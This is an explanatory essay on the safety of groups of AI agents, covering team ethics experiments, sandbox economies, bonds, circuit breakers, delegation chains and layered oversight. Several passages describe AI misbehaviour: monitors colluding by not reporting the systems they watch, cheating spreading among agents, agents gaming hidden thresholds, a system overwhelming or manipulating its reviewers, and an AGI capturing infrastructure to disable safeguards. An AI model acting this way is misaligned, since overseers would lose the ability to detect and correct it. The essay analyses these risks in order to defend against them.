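Single agents refused more tasks, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consultancy. People who rated a sample of the proposals without knowing their origin also scored the teams' work 0.38 to 0.72 lower on an ethics scale from 0 to 1. Transcripts suggest why the teams did worse. A manager agent split up the job, and agents with narrow tasks such as financial projections did not consider the ethics of the whole. Some agents with broader roles objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

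These results suggest that the problem lies in the group, since the same model reasoned about ethics when it was given the whole task. But Shen and colleagues then replaced Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5. The table shows how far a team's ethics score fell below a single agent's, on the same 0-to-1 scale.

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
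| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In two settings, the better model almost removed the gap between single agents and teams. Single agents' scores hardly changed, so the improvement was specific to behaviour in teams. On the news recommender, single agents and teams improved by the same amount, so the gap did not change. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap, but this is hard to interpret because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini struggled with basic tasks such as sending emails in the right format.

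The experiments on spreading faults therefore show that splitting up work can make a model behave worse than it does alone, and that a better model can prevent much of this, though not reliably. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but concedes that none of the studies it cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand, a standard no study could easily meet. The results for Opus 4.1 show that good behaviour by one agent is not enough evidence for a company about to deploy a team of agents that the team will behave well.

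### What mainstream safety work leaves out

DeepMind's own technical agenda concentrates on single systems. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) divide the risks of severe harm into four areas. In misuse, a user sets out to do harm with the AI. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. In a mistake, the AI causes harm without knowing that it will. Structural risks arise from interactions between people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm.

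The agenda covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside because each one may need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer cannot easily provide. They count most harms from many AIs acting for many people as structural. They still call governance "equally if not more important" than technical work. They also consider one kind of collusion, in which an AI monitor fails to report the system it is watching. Krier co-authored both this paper and *Distributional AGI Safety*.

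However, a single developer could act on some of the group failures that researchers have measured so far, so the reason for setting structural risks aside does not apply to all of them. All 100 Gemini agents ran DeepMind's model in an environment that DeepMind had built, so DeepMind could retrain the model, fix the grader or have someone read the complaints without waiting for a new institution. Testing how a model behaves in a team is also technical work that a developer can do alone. The argument for leaving the problem to governance is much stronger for pricing agents that belong to competing firms.

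Rohin Shah, the paper's lead author and DeepMind's head of AGI safety and alignment, described his priorities in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025. Shah considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but does not expect it by default. He favours practical research on problems that are likely in the next few models, and says the harder job is getting known safety measures into Gemini, where one change can upset many other requirements. He also wants outside experts to audit AI companies and governance to speed up, because he fears it will lag behind if AI accelerates research. These priorities are compatible with work on groups of agents, but if engineers' time is the main constraint, as Shah suggests, that work must compete with safeguards that already have a clear use.

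Richard Ngo raised a more basic objection in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, an essay from the time of GPT-3. Ngo expected AGIs to work in groups but found "little compelling explanation" of why many aligned AIs might together cause a catastrophe. Ngo discusses Andrew Critch's argument that people might fail to coordinate to use powerful AIs safely even if each AI were aligned with its user. Critch's example was the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading by competing firms made US share prices plunge. It is a poor example of a catastrophe because most prices recovered the same day.

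The best reply came from a reader, who pointed out that states have nearly started a nuclear war several times. Those crises did not require disloyal officials or weapons that disobeyed orders. AIs that faithfully served rival governments would inherit the rivalry, perhaps with more destructive technology. This is the mechanism Ngo found missing, but it does not show that AI would make such a war more likely, and the reader allowed that AIs might be better at coordinating. Experiments with agents that pursue separate interests have produced high prices and exhausted simulated fisheries, which are far from catastrophic. Another reader thought the argument gave people in AI governance a reason to care about multiple AIs, but gave technical alignment researchers no reason to change their approach.

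*Distributional AGI Safety* still calls for aligning individual agents. To enter the markets it proposes, an agent must be aligned, resist attacks, stop when an authorised overseer tells it to, and run inside its own sandbox. The disagreement is therefore about whether these checks are sufficient and how much effort should go into making groups safe.

There is some evidence that groups of AI systems get too little attention. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reviewed research that connects AI safety with AI ethics and found only six papers on whether individually safe systems are safe together, fewer than on any other theme. That count leaves out work within either field. More direct evidence comes from Anderson, who in August 2026 found only two examples of multi-agent tests in the system cards that developers publish with new models. These were some basic capability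 tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena.

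## Markets, boundaries and delegation rules as safeguards

Osindero and his co-authors want to make groups of agents safer mainly by designing the markets in which the agents trade. Market rules can apply to agents that belong to many companies, whereas a developer can retrain only its own.

### Sandbox economies

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, define a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Somebody may build one intentionally, or it may arise spontaneously as people adopt agents. Sandbox economies also differ in permeability, which is how far events inside can affect the human economy and the reverse. That gives four combinations:

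- Intentional and impermeable: researchers let agents trade play money on an isolated server to see what goes wrong.
- Intentional and permeable: in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents haggled over the real belongings of the company's employees, who then handed them over.
- Spontaneous and permeable: millions of personal assistants book hotels and bargain over prices on the ordinary web. With a fully open boundary, agents are simply taking part in the human economy.
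- Spontaneous and impermeable: agents on a coding platform start paying each other in spare computing credits that no shop accepts. Tomašev and colleagues think some separation could arise naturally if people and agents find it hard to do business with each other.

They expect a spontaneous, permeable economy unless something changes. Companies are already releasing agents and the protocols that connect them, and nobody alone controls how permeable the economy becomes. Suppose ten firms each decide whether to let their agents spend real money. A firm that does so earns 3 but adds 1 to the expected crash losses of every firm, including its own. Each firm therefore gains 2 by allowing it, whatever the others do. But if all ten allow it, each earns 3 and has expected losses of 10, leaving it 7 worse off than if none had.

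Their main warning is the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another in fractions of a second. A simple model shows how a fall in prices can feed on itself. If every 1% drop in price triggers enough selling to cause a further drop of $k$%, an initial drop $s$ grows to

$$s + ks + k^2s + \dots = \frac{s}{1-k} \quad \text{for } 0 \leq k < 1.$$

A 1% drop becomes 2% when $k = 0.5$ and 10% when $k = 0.9$. If $k$ reaches 1, the fall continues until something interrupts the selling. Agents in a sealed sandbox would lose only play money, but in a permeable one their owners could lose savings and suppliers could lose orders, so the crisis would spread to people who had never used an agent.

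Sealing the market completely would prevent this, but it would make the market useless, since its value comes from its effects outside. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Osindero and his co-authors also propose that agents get outside data through approved interfaces instead of the open web, and that people check payments, code and messages before these affect the real world. They concede that every useful opening is also a possible leak. Currency controls can slow the spread of financial losses, but they don't contain a stolen password or a malicious program, which could get out in a single message.

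### Four layers and four market rules

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes defence in depth, which means several layers of safeguards so that one can catch what another misses:

- Market design sets the prices, permissions and penalties under which agents deal with each other.
- Baseline agent safety sets an entry standard for every agent, including resistance to attack and a reliable way to stop it.
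- Monitoring and oversight covers automated surveillance, independent human inspectors, mock attacks and tools for tracing the cause of an incident.
- Regulation covers legal liability, technical standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power and international coordination.

Market design, the most distinctive layer, includes a fee on redundant data. When many agents search the same database, an agent that fills it with repetitive text makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. A program would therefore compare the meaning of each new entry with the verified entries already there. The fee would be high for an entry that was 95% redundant and low for new, verifiable information. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, a charge that makes people pay for the harm they impose on others.

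How well the fee works depends on how well redundancy is measured. A second laboratory's report confirming a surprising result may closely resemble the first report, but a careful reader needs that confirmation. Osindero and his co-authors accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that each kind of problem would need its own estimate of what information is worth.

For high-consequence tasks, an agent would also have to deposit a bond before starting work. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. Suppose that cheating earns an agent $g$, which it keeps even if caught, and that the overseer catches it with probability $q$. A bond of $B$ makes cheating unprofitable on average if

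$$qB > g.$$

To deter a $100 fraud, the bond must exceed $200 if the overseer catches half of all cheats, and $1,000 if it catches one in ten. Weak detection requires large bonds, which small honest businesses may not be able to afford. Bonds would also do little to stop pricing agents that learn to keep prices high without an agreement, because an overseer may find neither malice nor negligence. For these cases, the authors suggest searching trading records for suspicious patterns.

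A bond works only if an agent that cheats can't return under another name. Every agent would therefore need a cryptographic identity (a digital signature that others can't forge), which a central directory would link to a verified legal owner. Any agents that an agent helped create would need the same. Investigators could then trace a harmful transaction to a person or company, but that wouldn't settle who was at fault if twenty agents with different owners each contributed a little. Osindero and his co-authors point to company law, under which courts can hold a firm liable as a single body. But a firm has assets and a registered address, and a group of agents that formed an hour ago may have neither.

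The last of these rules is a circuit breaker, which slows or stops trading when activity looks dangerous. Triggers could include a sudden rise in transactions, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents producing new tools unusually fast. The first response would be local, such as raising transaction costs or limiting the speed of particular agents. A more serious alarm would pause all non-essential activity until someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. In the model of a crash, higher costs reduce $k$ and a pause stops the selling.

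Capable agents may learn to stay just below a fixed threshold. Osindero and his co-authors would therefore keep the triggers hidden and change them, as financial auditors do with some of their tests. But secrecy makes it harder for traders to tell whether the operator is applying the rules fairly.

### Who pays for safer agents

Safety checks take time and computing power. If a checked agent charges $12 for a job and an unchecked one charges $10, a buyer who can't tell them apart will choose the cheaper agent. Checked agents then lose business, which economists call adverse selection. Osindero and his co-authors propose safety certificates, which would let checked agents charge more.

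Certificates help buyers who want safety for themselves, but give them little reason to spend an extra $2 to prevent harm to strangers, so fees or legal liability would have to make the unchecked agent more expensive. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes making certain checks compulsory for sensitive work such as financial transactions and health data. It also calls for a minimum level of reliability for all users, because safety could otherwise become a luxury good.

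### An auction with equal budgets

Markets can also be unfair even when nobody breaks a rule, because some people can afford better agents than others. Tomašev and colleagues adapt an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing time. The result passes the "envy test" if no user would prefer another's resources and leftover currency to their own.

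Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and unspent credits keep their value. A database licence is worth 30 credits to Ana and 70 to Ben. A block of computing time is worth 80 to Ana and 50 to Ben. The licence is sold first. In each sale, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid.

If both agents bid what each item is worth to their user, Ben gets the licence for 30 and Ana gets the computing time for 50. Neither envies the other, because each values their own result more. Ana values hers at $80 + 50 = 130$ and Ben's at $30 + 70 = 100$. Ben values his at $70 + 70 = 140$ and Ana's at $50 + 50 = 100$.

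Now suppose Ana's agent is better at predicting bids. It guesses how much Ben wants the licence and bids 69 for it. Ben still wins but pays 69, which leaves him 31 credits to bid for the computing time. Ana gets it for 31 instead of 50. Her computing time and remaining credits are worth $80 + 69 = 149$ to her, while Ben's licence and remaining credits are worth $70 + 31 = 101$ to him. He would value what she has at $50 + 69 = 119$, so the auction fails the envy test even though the budgets were equal. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that better agents may bid better. They also note that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one.

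Project Deal provides some evidence, although its agents haggled instead of bidding in a formal auction. NDTV's *Anthropic ran strange AI marketplace with agents buying and selling* dates the week-long trial to December 2025. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each to spend, and its model Claude interviewed them before trading. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* describes four parallel versions of the market. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, and the other two randomly gave some people the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Nobody approved deals during the runs, and participants learned only afterwards which model had represented them.

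The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. In the mixed markets, Opus earned sellers an average of $2.68 more per item and saved buyers $2.45. These differences are sizeable at such prices, yet people with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage. The participants were colleagues trading unwanted belongings, so the gap may be a different size in other markets. But if people can't tell that their agent has done badly, asking them whether they envy anyone will not reveal the unfairness.

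### Handing a task to another agent

Agents delegate to each other as well as trade. *Intelligent AI Delegation* defines delegation as handing over a task along with authority, responsibility and accountability for the result. The amount of oversight should depend on the task. Osindero and his two co-authors list eleven relevant characteristics, and two matter most here. Verifiability is how easily somebody can check the result, and reversibility is how far somebody can undo its effects. The table applies them to four examples.

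| Task | Easy to check? | Easy to undo? | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code that has thorough tests | Yes | Yes | Run the tests and reassign the job if they fail |
| Selling shares at a set price | Yes | No | Check the order first and stop if anything is wrong |
| Drafting a research summary | No | Yes | Choose a trusted agent and ask an expert to review the draft |
| Sending an offer to settle a lawsuit | No | No | Have a person approve the offer before it goes out |

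One proposed safeguard is to split a task whose result is too hard to check into smaller pieces until somebody can check each one. This works better for software than for tasks that require judgment. For example, a lawyer can verify every fact in a settlement offer and still not know whether making the offer is wise.

Responsibility becomes harder to maintain when agents delegate in a chain. Suppose a user asks agent A to book a hotel for her father, who uses a wheelchair. A asks agent B for a step-free room near the station for under £100. B asks agent C for a room near the station for under £100, and C books a non-refundable one up two flights of stairs. C has followed its instructions, and nothing in them would have set off a safety filter. *Intelligent AI Delegation* uses a term from research on organisations, "zone of indifference", for the range of orders that people carry out without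 questioning them. In a long chain, small misunderstandings can pass through many agents because each falls within the range that the next agent doesn't question.

The proposed remedy is to make each agent responsible for the whole task it accepted. A may have no contract with C and no way to inspect its work, so B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A then judges whether B is a competent checker. If something goes wrong, A holds B liable, and B seeks compensation from C. This settles who pays for the hotel room, but it might not prevent the mistake. B's order to C had already left out the wheelchair requirement, so the booking will pass when B checks it against that order. A can catch the error only by comparing the result with the user's original request.

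Osindero and his co-authors propose "liability firebreaks" for longer delegation chains. At set points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. The first option requires an owner or insurer who can pay. The second requires the human attention that delegation was meant to save, and it can leave a person formally responsible for decisions they don't understand.

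### Too many decisions for people to check

These proposals repeatedly call for human approval, but people may have far too many decisions to review. If agents take a million actions a day and software flags 1% of them, people receive 10,000 requests. At five minutes each, the reviews take 833 hours, or a full working day for more than 100 people. Reviewers who see too many false alarms may start approving requests automatically. Osindero and his co-authors also warn that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers.

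Speed is another problem. In the 100-agent DeepMind experiment that Constantin described, cheating spread in 27 minutes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that current institutions rely on oversight at human speed, and predicts that some will become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper.

Tomašev and colleagues would have AI overseers watch the market and enforce simple rules. A second automated tier could freeze accounts or transactions while it gathered evidence, and human experts would decide only cases that were new, complex or high-stakes. This would keep the experts' workload manageable, but they would see only what the automated tiers passed on to them.

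### When the layers fail together

Osindero and his co-authors don't expect any one safeguard to be enough. They argue that the layers will be robust together if their failures are largely uncorrelated. Suppose each of the four layers misses 10% of dangerous failures. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all four is

$$0.1^4 = 0.0001 = 0.01\%.$$

Of a million dangerous failures, 100 would get through. Now suppose that 1% of failures exploit a weakness that all four layers share, while each layer still misses 10% overall. Each layer then misses about 9.1% of the other failures, and the total that gets through is

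$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.091^4 \approx 1\%.$$

About 10,000 failures now get through instead of 100. Four layers still let through ten times fewer failures than one, but they would have let through a thousand times fewer if their misses were independent.

If the traders, the overseer that rules on bonds and the monitor that looks for collusion all run on the same model, they are likely to share a weakness, and one deceptive message might fool all of them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls heavy dependence on a few models or safety-training methods "cognitive monoculture" and lists it among the threats to the whole system. Using models from different developers should help, although they may share training data and blind spots. The layers also rely on the same records, so monitors, investigators and insurers may all miss an event that isn't in the market's log.

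Control of the central infrastructure could be the most serious weakness the safeguards share. Whoever runs the identity directory and circuit breakers can exclude a rival or ignore an ally's misconduct. Osindero and his co-authors warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture this infrastructure and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. Spreading control among several bodies reduces the danger but may slow an emergency stop. The authors favour multiple independent overseers but leave open how to keep those who govern the market honest.

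### What companies have built by late 2026

DeepMind took up part of this agenda in "Three Layers of Agent Security", a guide for policymakers published in June 2026. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes the three layers as individual agents, multi-agent systems, and the wider ecosystem, where the aim is to strengthen cyber defenders and society's resilience. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* reports that DeepMind warned of a "narrow window" for agreeing security protocols before multi-agent systems spread worldwide. *Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today* (Montti, 2026) reports that a senior DeepMind scientist said the same month that any system of web agents will naturally fail at scale.

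Monitoring is further along than market design. Shah and Flynn report that a DeepMind prototype has reviewed a million coding-agent tasks, and that the results helped the company build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. DeepMind plans to accept delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions but to block especially dangerous ones before they happen, much as *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends. Most of the flagged events came from agents that misunderstood a request or were too eager to complete it. Bonds can't deter an honest misunderstanding, though they may encourage owners to test their agents more carefully.

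Google has also turned some of these ideas into products. Its Agent Anomaly Detection looks for suspicious behaviour, policy violations and misuse of tools (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*). In November, Google released a preview of a system in which a judge model can block an agent's tool call before it runs if the call would break the customer's rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) sets out practices shared across the industry for securing models, tools and the software around them, along with problems that still need research.

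A company can adopt most of these measures for its own agents without anyone else's agreement. Market-wide bonds, identity rules and circuit breakers require rival companies to accept a common authority, and *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that many of its measures are not yet fully developed in practice. Project Deal tested whether agents could trade, not whether such rules could contain a crash or stop a determined cheat. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised pilots with narrow purposes, such as managing a university campus's electricity, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water. These would apply the rules where mistakes have real consequences but a local operator can still step in.
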